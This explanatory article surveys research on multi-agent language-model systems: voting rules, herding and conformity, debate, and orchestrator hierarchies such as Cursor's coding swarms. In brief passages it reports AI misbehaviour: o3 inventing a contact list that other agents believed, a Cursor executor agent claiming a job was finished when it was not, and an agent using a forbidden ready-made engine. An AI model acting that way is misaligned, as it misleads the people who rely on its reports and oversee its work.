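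The choice of rule seldom mattered this much when Zhao and colleagues had copies of one model rank the answers to multiple-choice questions. With GPT-4 and four options per question, plurality scored 82.5% and Borda 81.9%. Ranked ballots helped some weaker models when there were ten options. Borda raised GPT-3.5 from 26.5% to 28.5% and Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, from 22.2% to 24.5%. Borda was also better than plurality at ruling out wrong answers, which helps when a person or a stronger model will choose from a shortlist. Copies of one model often share a first choice, so their lower rankings can rarely change the winner.

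### What Arrow's theorem rules out

No way of counting rankings avoids every odd result. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He proved that only dictatorships, in which the group's ranking always follows one particular voter's, meet two conditions: the group ranks A above B whenever every voter does, and the group's order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two.

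Plurality fails the second condition. Suppose the three agents that ranked rejecting the login change first now rank it last. Repair then has five first choices and beats accept, though no agent has changed how it ranks repair against accept. Comparing options two at a time meets both conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. If three agents rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A and three rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by six to three.

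Zhao and colleagues take Arrow's theorem to mean that every electoral system has some fundamental flaw, which is broader than what Arrow proved. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, so it does not cover k-of-n rules for accepting or rejecting a proposal. It also applies only to rankings. If agents score each option and the highest total wins, the group's order of A and B depends only on the scores of those two. But an option that more than half of the agents like best can still lose under this rule.

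The theorem also does not cover how often a rule finds the correct answer. Sah and Stiglitz noted in 1988 that social choice theory, the field Arrow founded, combines the preferences of people who want different things, while the members of their committees share a goal and differ only in their judgments. Agents that review code for one company also share a goal, so the company can choose a voting rule by testing its accuracy. Arrow's result matters more when agents represent people with conflicting interests. But it also implies that, in both kinds of group, whoever writes the list of options can change which one wins by adding an option that has no chance of winning.

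### Ballot format and the order of options

A vote also depends on how the prompt asks for it. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared how 180 students and 180 simulated voters chose to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 city projects in Zurich. The simulated voters ran on GPT-4 Turbo or LLaMA-2 70B. Each group voted in four formats: approving any number of projects, choosing exactly five, ranking five, and dividing ten points among projects.

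Yang and colleagues measured how closely the project rankings from the four voting formats agreed, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and about 0.45 for LLaMA-2, which means that two formats ordered a given pair of projects the same way about 90%, 86% and 73% of the time, respectively. Some of LLaMA-2's inconsistency came from poor arithmetic, since its voters often handed out more than their ten points.

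The order of the list also affected the results. When Yang and colleagues reversed it, LLaMA-2's new ranking had a weak negative correlation with the old one (τ = −0.2). Reversing the list affected GPT-4 less, but reversing only the projects' ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the ranking. The models did not simply favor whatever came first. Individual voters gave convincing reasons for their choices in every version, so the problem was visible only in the totals, and a person who read a few of the responses would have missed it.

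The best ballot format seems to depend on the model. In the Zurich vote, GPT-4 was most consistent when dividing points, and Yang and colleagues suggest this format may suit agents better than ranking. But Zhao and colleagues found that most of their models did worse with scores than with rankings. On school science questions, ten Llama 3 8B agents got 71% right by plurality vote and 44% when they rated each answer and the highest total won. GPT-4 got 93% right with either method.

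These models are all old now, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the order of the options. The test is easy to repeat by running the same vote with the options rearranged. Giving each agent its own random order also helps, because an order effect can push all the agents toward the same option when they read the same list, but tends to cancel out when the lists are shuffled.

### Voting against consensus

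*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared three consensus protocols with four kinds of vote. Each group had three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert roles. The consensus rules required more than half of the agents, more than 66%, or all of them to agree. Two agents out of three satisfy both of the first two rules, so the experiment tested only two levels of consensus. For the votes, the agents discussed for three rounds and then cast a simple, ranked, points or approval ballot. If they tied, they discussed for another round and voted again, up to a limit of five rounds.

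Three of the six question sets mainly tested knowledge, and the other three mainly tested reasoning. Voting outperformed consensus by an average of 13.2 percentage points on reasoning, while consensus led by 2.8 points on knowledge. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend choosing the rule based on the type of task.

The results behind the reasoning average vary widely. Voting led by 26.4 points on MuSR (murder mysteries), 13.1 on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and only 0.2 on StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning questions). The lead on the murder mysteries disappeared when Kaesberg and colleagues repeated the test with the larger Llama 3 70B. Consensus then scored 60.9% and voting 59.6%, while a single agent that reasoned step by step scored 66.8%. According to Kaesberg and colleagues, the small model had failed to follow the instructions on this task under the consensus rules but the larger one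 followed them, so the biggest difference in the comparison was mostly due to instruction-following.

With the larger model, voting still beat consensus on reading comprehension, 69.9 to 56.4. But a single agent scored 69.5, so voting added almost nothing and consensus lowered the score. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and the correct response is to say so. With the small model, consensus did better than voting on those questions, and the strictest rule did best. Consensus fell behind on the questions that had an answer. On the knowledge questions, consensus's lead shrank from 2.8 points to 0.7 with the larger model, which is well within the variation between runs.

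Consensus groups also stopped sooner, after 1.4 rounds of discussion on average, compared with 3.4 for voting groups. In a separate test on StrategyQA, longer discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, so discussion length may explain some of the differences between the two kinds of rule.

Approval voting, in which an agent may vote for as many answers as it likes, failed because the agents tended to approve every answer, which produced repeated ties. On a broad test of knowledge, the small model's groups had not reached a decision by the fifth round in 59% of cases. Agents don't always approve so freely. In the Zurich vote, GPT-4 typically approved 5 of the 24 projects, while the students typically approved 10.

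### Does the best rule depend on model size?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *L-MAD* on 264 questions about Japanese civil law. The agents read one or more articles of the Civil Code and decided whether a statement about a legal situation followed from them. Groups of three either talked until they agreed or discussed the question and then held a ranked vote. The table gives average accuracy over three years of exam questions. Its last column shows the best of four methods without discussion, one of which was to take the majority of three separate answers.

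| Model | Consensus | Ranked vote | Best without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.5% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% | 68.5% | 73.1% |

Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models and worse with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the discussion. Larger models find and correct each other's mistakes, while smaller ones tend to go along with the first answer, and voting lets them keep their own.

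The explanation is plausible, but four models are little evidence for it. The leads of 2 to 4 points are not much larger than the variation between runs. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it's debatable whether it counts as a large model. Kaesberg and colleagues didn't find the same pattern. On knowledge questions, their small model did better with consensus, and the advantage shrank with the large one. Two of the four models in the legal test did better without any discussion. With Qwen3-32B, a majority of three separate answers beat both rules.

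As with Kohli's nine judges, a split vote in the legal test was a sign that the answer was less reliable. About a quarter of the votes by mid-sized models were split, and these were right 48% of the time, no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. Unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sending split votes to a human expert and automating the unanimous ones. Sending split votes to an expert is sound, but unanimous votes were still wrong about 30% of the time, which is far too often for automating legal decisions. A consensus protocol doesn't flag unreliable answers in this way, because the agents have to settle their disagreement before the group can answer.

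### Writing answers before talking

In a typical discussion, one agent proposes an answer and the others respond to it. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that the later agents often just polished the first answer instead of offering their own, so they tried two remedies on StrategyQA. In the first, every agent wrote an answer before seeing anyone else's, and the discussion then went on as usual. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. In the second, the agents also started with separate answers but had no conversation. In each later round, they saw only the previous round's solutions and revised their own. This raised accuracy by 7.4 points, but it works only with a vote because the agents can't negotiate an agreement.

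Both remedies made the agents' final answers less alike, but variety alone was not enough to raise accuracy much. When agents were told to be critical of earlier answers, their final answers varied as much as under the second remedy, yet accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Having agents share their reasoning but not their conclusions made the answers more alike and lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Kaesberg and colleagues tested these changes on only one set of questions, the one on which voting and consensus had scored almost the same.

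## Discussion, herding and groupthink

When agents can read one another's answers, each answer gives the next agent a reason to agree. Suppose the nine reviewers of the login code give their verdicts one after another, and each reads the earlier ones. The first two approve. The third finds something odd in the logout function, but two reviewers have already approved the same lines, so it approves too. The fourth sees three approvals. Each agent that defers to the majority makes it look stronger to the next one, although its approval adds no information about the code.

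A simple example shows how much herding can reduce accuracy. If nine agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority in a secret ballot is wrong 2% of the time. If they instead vote in turn, and each copies the leading verdict once it is two votes ahead, the group is wrong about 6% of the time. The first two agents are both wrong 4% of the time, and everyone else then follows them. The rest of the errors occur when the first two disagree and a later pair starts the wrong trend. Copying is sensible for each agent, since two verdicts are better evidence than its own reading, but the group loses the later agents' independent judgments.

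### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes an experiment in which large groups of agents settled on one of two arbitrary options, with no reward for agreeing. *Science Advances* published the paper in 2026 under a slightly different title. Öz (2026) reported on the experiment in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

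The two opinions are just letters, and half of the agents start with each. At each step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all its "friends" and their current opinions, and asks it to choose an opinion to support. Each agent gets about ten turns and has no memory of earlier steps.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group by m, the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the size of the group. The probability that the next agent picks the first opinion is approximately

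P(m) = ½ · [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The single parameter β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went slightly against a narrow majority.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. With β = 0, the next agent chooses at random. With β = 1, it has a 60% chance of picking the first opinion, the same as the share of agents that already hold it, so the lead stays about the same on average. With β = 2, the chance is 69% and the lead grows. When β is below 1, any lead tends to shrink toward an even split.

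A majority force above 1 doesn't guarantee full agreement. With β = 2, the majority grows to about 98% of the agents and then levels off, because as many agents leave it as return to it. Even in a unanimous group, each agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β) on its turn. In a group of N agents, fewer than one agent per round does so on average if β is above ½ ln N, roughly the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive for full agreement. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time needed to reach full agreement grows only logarithmically with N above the threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold practically never agrees fully.

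Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but in most of the models the force weakened as the group grew. A group can reliably agree only up to the size at which the force falls to the required level. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. De Marzo and colleagues also started with 150 Llama agents and split any group that failed to agree by opinion. The groups kept splitting into smaller ones until they were stable.

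More capable models could agree in larger groups. The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. However, this trend is based on a few models from 2023 and 2024, and the agreement time for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from one run.

Researchers disagree about why the majority force weakens. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which repeated the measurements, attributes the weakening to perception. Its agents followed a three-to-one majority at every group size but became worse at detecting a narrow majority as the list of opinions grew. De Marzo and colleagues had found that the models could count items in lists of different lengths about equally well, and concluded that the social setting of the prompt mattered. If perception is the limit, stating the totals in the prompt should let much larger groups agree.

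The experiment used letters because the models strongly preferred "yes" to "no". Reviewers who vote yes or no on a code change may therefore lean toward approval before reading it.

### Biases that grow with the group

Flint et al. studied agents that never see the whole group. In their naming game, a program repeatedly pairs two agents at random, and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five encounters, and its prompt doesn't mention a wider population. The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word for every possible memory state. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups, which made very large groups practical.

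In groups of 24, interaction changed the models' initial preferences in three ways. Llama 3.1 agents that leaned toward "Mexican" over "American" agreed on "Mexican" even more often as a group. Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African". Agents that individually preferred "straight" to "gay" agreed on "gay" as a group. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups running Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those running GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

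An agent's first choice shows which word it prefers before it has any memory, while its later choices depend on what it has seen. A model may respond more strongly to a few recent matches on one word than to matches on the other, which would explain how a group can settle on a different word from the one its members first preferred.

The preference became stronger as groups grew. With GPT-4o, the share of groups that agreed on "African" was 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only with six or more agents.

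Chance decides many outcomes in small groups, because a few lucky matches early on can fill most agents' memories with one word. In large groups, this luck averages out. Flint et al. describe the limit of an infinitely large group with the equation

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. In most cases, one or both of the two words are stable outcomes. If both are stable, the starting point determines which word the group settles on, and the models' initial preferences usually lead it to the same word every time.

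Larger groups thus became more predictable in the naming game but less able to agree in De Marzo's experiment. The difference probably comes from what the agents see. In the naming game, they see a partner's last few choices, which take up the same space in the prompt however large the population is, while in De Marzo's experiment they see a list of everyone's opinions, which gets longer as the group grows.

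Flint et al. tested only groups in which every agent ran the same model, and the agents chose between two words, neither of which was correct. In an additional test, agents also exchanged short reasons for their choices, and bias still appeared and grew with group size. A company that tests three agents before deploying a thousand could easily miss such a bias.

### When agreement costs the right answer

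Agreeing on an arbitrary option is harmless and often useful. Agents that write parts of one program need to use the same date format, but it hardly matters which one. Agreement is groupthink only if the group loses a better answer. Nautilus' *What Makes Group Decisions Go Wrong and Right* recounts that the psychologist Irving Janis used the term for a decline in a group's thinking and moral judgment under pressure from its members. His examples included the Bay of Pigs invasion.

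*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study in which Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia tested whether models give up answers they otherwise get right. They adapted Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people gave obviously wrong answers to match a group. The models had to choose which of two lines was the same length as a third. They always answered correctly alone, but began to choose the wrong line when told in the prompt that other participants had chosen it. They conformed more when these participants were described as scientists or judges than as kids or chatbots.

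In another follow-up, groups of 50 agents discussed 100 pairs of opposing positions on subjects such as environmental policy. Dolan reports that an early majority could lock a group into a position that its members would have rejected individually. A few agents that stubbornly supported the position could also cause this, and the group kept the position after they were removed.

A false claim can spread in the same way during ordinary work. In AI Village, a project in which several models work together on open-ended tasks, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Every other agent believed the list existed, and they lost more than eight hours, according to a passage quoted in Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* (2026). Copying helped the same project's agents in a gaming competition. Agents announced which games they were winning, others switched to those games,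 and the copiers scored higher than they would have alone. Agents that didn't share information kept playing the game they had started with. An agent can soon tell from its score whether switching games was worthwhile, but the agents had no such test for the contact list.

Groups can also lose a good answer by compromising. Pappu and Zou (2026) studied teams in which some agents knew more than others. The teams had more trouble using the experts' knowledge than recognizing who the experts were. They tended to average expert and non-expert views, especially when the team was large, and teams that compromised more did worse. Compromising also made teams more robust against agents that tried to mislead them, so telling agents to defer to an expert could make a team more vulnerable if the supposed expert is wrong or hostile.

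Discussion should be most useful when each agent knows something the others don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested groups of agents that each held part of the evidence. According to 冷眸's Chinese account of the study, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), most groups struggled to combine what they knew. Even the best picked the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the evidence. More skeptical agents suppressed correct objections, while more open ones were easier to manipulate.

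Agents also agree more than people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) replayed the discussions of 500 human groups on the Wason task, a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, replacing each person with an agent that started from that person's original answer. The agent groups reached full agreement far more often than the human groups, which did so 24% of the time. One likely reason is that 20.1% of the people never spoke, compared with 0.2% of the agents, but the agent groups still agreed more often when the comparison excluded groups with silent members.

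Discussion improved the accuracy of 41% of the human groups, 61% of the groups of ordinary chat agents and 85% of the groups of agents that reasoned at length first, so the extra agreement in this test may not have been groupthink. However, the Wason task is famous, so the models may have known the solution from their training data.

### Debate and voting on the same budget

A debate uses more computing than a single round of answers. Three agents answering in each of three rounds produce nine answers, so a fair comparison is with a vote among nine separate answers. Many early comparisons used a single agent instead. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that groups often beat single agents on arithmetic and software tasks but used more computing, so part of their advantage may have come from producing more answers.

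De Marzo's formula suggests that a round of debate doesn't change the expected share of correct agents if agents merely move toward each answer in proportion to how many others hold it. A stronger pull toward the majority has much the same effect as adding votes, so it helps only on questions most agents already get right. Debate can do better than adding votes only if correct arguments persuade agents more often than incorrect ones do.

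That apparently didn't happen in a test by Laddha and colleagues, in which three agents running small models judged whether solutions to problems were correct. Each agent gave a separate verdict, then they criticized one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration, whether the agents ran different models or the same one. This is stronger evidence against debate than an equal-budget comparison would give, since each debating agent could produce up to six verdicts instead of one.

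The result is different when agents exchange discoveries that they can test. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents without assigned roles shared their work through a common directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a communicating team solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with team size. Four communicating agents also wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best of four independent agents needed 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution needed 2,461.

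Here, "best" means the highest score among the independent attempts, which requires a way to score them. Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computing is limited or progress is hard to measure. A program's size is easy to measure, so agents that adopt a teammate's shorter version are following evidence. In a debate over an ambiguous question, agents may have little evidence except how confident the others sound and how many there are.

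Even when results can be tested, communication doesn't always reduce the computing needed to get them. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. 冷眸 reports that agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way using about 27 million output tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the 266 were outside the directories that the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

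### Showing names and votes

How much agents herd also depends on what they see when they vote. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a group made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. At each step, an agent could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and a new answer restarted the voting. By default, the agents could not see who had written an answer or how others had voted.

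On a set of graduate-level science questions, Tian and colleagues changed one of these settings at a time:

| What agents could see | Result | Default | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote each answer | GPT-5 votes for its own answer | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| Who wrote each answer | GPT-5's answer wins | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| Who wrote each answer | The vote ends in a tie | 14.1% | 23.2% |
| Votes already cast | The answer with the first vote wins | 54.1% | 67.8% |

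Showing names made it harder for the group to agree, because agents voted for themselves more often. Showing votes made agreement easier, and some agents wrote that they chose an answer because it already had a majority. The four measures describe how the agents voted, so they show that herding increased but not how many correct answers the group lost as a result.

The group sometimes rejected correct answers even when names and votes were hidden. For 95.5% of the questions, at least one agent found the right answer, but the group chose the right answer for only 87.4%. The best single model scored 85.9%, and the 1.5-point difference from the group could be due to chance. In one failure, Claude noticed that a very bright star would overload a telescope's detector, but the other three agents missed the problem and outvoted Claude. In a success, Claude saw that the others had calculated different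 distances to a quasar, so it checked and corrected its own calculation, and the group agreed on the right value.

These results favor hiding names and votes until every agent has voted. The agents can still read the proposed answers and the arguments for them, so a disagreement can prompt an agent to check its work. The names and votes can stay in the record, where a human overseer can see them throughout.

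### Separate searches for a proof

Long before they vote, agents can also get stuck on the same approach and keep refining it, even if the solution requires a different one. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Stanford, calls such an approach an "idea basin".

A single agent can also get stuck on an idea, apparently because its own earlier messages influence it much as a majority would. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of one agent on the same research task often stopped improving at very different scores, and that much more computing didn't close the gap. The remedy was to periodically copy the agent's files into several parallel runs, each with an empty chat history, and continue from the run with the highest score. Over 13 tasks, this improved the average score by 44% compared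 with taking the best of several ordinary runs on the same computing budget.

Lattimer and colleagues tried to combine separate exploration with teamwork on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a test based on research-level mathematics. All their agents ran GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems, and a team of four solved 57%. A third system, which worked in phases, solved 78%. It first explored alternative lines of reasoning, so that one early idea wouldn't dominate the search. When it had a promising answer, a team of agents checked it, so agents worked together mainly after they had something definite to criticize.

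These percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems. The phased system's lead over the independent agents is large, but its lead over the team of four is only five problems and could partly be luck. The scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from exploring more ideas and how much from checking answers better.

Lattimer and colleagues also used a test called ProgramLab to compare ten agents working as one group with the same ten divided into separate teams. Dividing agents into teams can stop a bad early idea from reaching everyone, but it also slows the spread of good ideas. The better arrangement depended on the task, and its advantage was up to 13 percentage points.

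## Orchestrators, planners and workers

In a hierarchy, the workers usually don't see one another's answers, so those answers can't influence them. But the workers get most of their information about the task from the orchestrator, which relies mostly on their reports for information about their work.

### One review, step by step

Suppose an orchestrator and eight workers review login code that has a flaw. A customer who logs out on one device stays logged in on another. One file creates a separate login record for each device, and the logout function, in another file, deletes only one record. Each file looks reasonable on its own, so an agent has to read both to see the flaw.

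In a code review, the orchestrator first splits the task among workers. Suppose there is a bug in how two files work together. If the orchestrator gives each worker one file, the two workers who read those files will each find their file correct, and no worker has the job of checking how the files fit together. Splitting the review by what customers do (log in, log out, reset a password) would give one worker both files, but the orchestrator has to choose how to split the task before anyone has read the code closely.

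The orchestrator's brief for each worker leaves out most of what the user said. For example, the user may have mentioned that many customers use both a phone and a laptop. If the worker is told only to check that logout works, it may test one device and report success. Limits on what the agents may do, including ethical ones, can get lost in the same way.

Next, the orchestrator dispatches the workers. They can safely run at the same time only if none needs another's result. A worker that tests the code while another is repairing it may report on a version that no longer exists. UT Austin's lecture slides *Parallel subagents* list two common misunderstandings: that tasks with different names must be independent, and that giving each agent its own copy of the code prevents conflicts.

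The orchestrator checks the workers' reports but doesn't see the work itself, and a short report may leave out an important detail. For example, a worker may report that "all tests pass" when no test used two devices. The orchestrator could read the files too, but the main value of subagents is to keep such material out of its context window, as Garg argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026).

The orchestrator still has to merge eight reports into one verdict. If one worker mentions the separate records in its last paragraph and the other seven approve, the orchestrator may treat the remark as minor. It also decides when to stop, and if it stops too early, no worker investigates the questions it forgot to assign. A program can enforce a limit on time or cost, but noticing a missing part takes a check that doesn't depend on the orchestrator's plan, such as comparing the work with the user's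 original list of requirements.

With more workers, the reports can overwhelm a single orchestrator. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* recommends two "feature leads" with two or three specialists each, instead of six subagents under one orchestrator. The orchestrator then reads only two reports, but each is a summary of summaries. If each summary keeps a given detail 90% of the time, a detail that must pass through three summaries reaches the top 73% of the time. According to Hightower's *Claude Managed Agents X* (2026), Anthropic's Managed Agents service allows only one level of delegation, so one coordinator deals with every worker.

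### Twenty equal agents and a locked file

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, first tried to run a large project with agents of equal status. Its engineer Wilson Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) how they coordinated through a shared file. To claim a task, an agent locked the file so that no other agent could write to it, added its entry and released the lock.

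Some agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it, and others changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then let agents read the file freely but rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or for the project as a whole.

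ScaleMAS has no orchestrator either, but its agents add findings to a shared store, and findings don't conflict the way edits to the same file do. Agents working on a research question may also need less agreement on who does the hard part, since any agent that finds the key document can publish it.

### Planners, workers and a browser

In *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026), Lin recounts how Cursor tried several hierarchies before finding one that worked. In the first, a planner wrote a complete plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change until the next round.

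Cursor next removed the judge and had the executor do the planning as well. The executor now had to plan, research, hand out tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the job was done. It began to pause at random, stopped launching new workers, wrote code itself and said it had finished when it hadn't. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs at once.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can give part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and has no contact with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a handoff note describing what it did, its concerns, any unexpected findings and any departures from the instructions. The planner can therefore learn things it didn't think to ask about.

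An earlier version of Cursor's system also had an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all work and resolved conflicts between changes. Hundreds of workers had to wait for this one agent, so Cursor removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

As a test, Cursor had the agents build a web browser, called FastRender, from scratch. They ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin told Willison for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. People could stop the agents during a run but not redirect them. Lin's January account includes the judge in the system that built the browser, but in the February account Cursor had already removed it.

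Cursor also stopped requiring that every change be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could halt the project while many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. Once Cursor allowed small errors, agents usually fixed them within a few changes, and Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady. He suggests a final cleanup before release.

Many of the remaining problems came from the instructions, since a vague sentence given to hundreds of workers can lead to a great deal of unwanted code. Agents told to implement the official web specifications spent time on features that few sites use. A request for "many tasks" produced only a few, while a request for 20 to 100 produced far more. The agents also used existing software for parts of a browser they were supposed to build from scratch, because nobody had told them which libraries to avoid. One brought in a ready-made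 JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the agents who were writing one.

### How good was the browser?

The first outside reactions were skeptical, partly because the project's automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor added them within days, and Willison (2026) got the browser to run, as he describes in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page looked mostly right, except for unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison was impressed that pages were legible at all. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, said he wouldn't replace Chrome with the browser.

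*We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), an independent analysis by Software Improvement Group, gave the code 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that changing this code would take about four times as long as changing four-star code. The architecture scored 2.1 stars because the components depend too heavily on one another. The firm sells the tool it used. The analysis measured how the code is organized, not whether the browser displays pages correctly.

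The components may be tightly connected because separate planners each built a part and no agent looked after the whole. A single agent writing that much code might have produced the same result, but nobody ran that comparison.

The size of the project is also a poor measure of what the agents achieved. Lin reports over a million lines of code, while Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put it at more than 3 million, according to Digital Today. In late January 2026, Willison described a basic page renderer that one engineer built with one agent in three days and 20,000 lines. The engineer could correct the agent along the way, which Cursor's swarm didn't allow. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate that the browser took 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

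### Rebuilding SQLite

In July 2026, Cursor compared that swarm with a redesigned one on a task that is easier to score (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). Each swarm got the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and had to write the program from scratch without internet access, source code or tests. Cursor then measured the share of a hidden set of database queries that each resulting program answered correctly.

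After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, depending on which models it used, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new swarm eventually reached 100%.

The old swarm's worst run used Grok 4.5 for all agents. It made 68,000 commits (saved changes to the code) in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new swarm, but most of them seem to have been wasted. By the time Cursor paused the run, agents had run into more than 70,000 merge conflicts (incompatible changes by two agents to the same code), including 7,771 in one file. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. The old swarm's planners, unaware of each other, had also duplicated each other's work, and the project ended up with three separate SQL packages.

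Several of Cursor's changes address information lost between agents. Planners now make design decisions themselves and must ensure that no two branches decide the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision links to the document. If two planners contradict each other anyway, another agent reconciles the documents.

A neutral agent now also resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the conflicting change or abandon their own. This partly reverses Cursor's decision to remove the integrator, made when it thought workers could handle conflicts. But only conflicting changes go through the new agent, so other workers don't have to wait for it.

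Cursor also added several reviewers and gave them different material to review. One might read a worker's full transcript, another only its output and a third only the code. Lin suspects these reviews contributed a lot to the result. As with votes, more reviewers help only if they miss different mistakes, and Cursor doesn't report how often its reviewers missed the same ones.

Cursor changed so much at once that the experiment can't show which change helped most. SQLite's source code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training. Also, few projects start with an 835-page description of what the program should do.

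The cost depended mostly on the workers. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists the cost of each run of the new swarm:

| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. They cost $9,373 in the most expensive run and $411 in the cheapest, where the planner accounted for about two thirds of the total cost. The planner's choices also affect how many tokens the workers use. Fable 5 used far fewer tokens for planning than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many as Opus 4.8's workers, so the run cost more overall.

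### What AI laboratories report

Anthropic's research tool has a lead agent that sends subagents to search for different parts of an answer. It scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on the company's own test, according to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*. But the amount of text the agents processed explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from processing more text rather than from the hierarchy.

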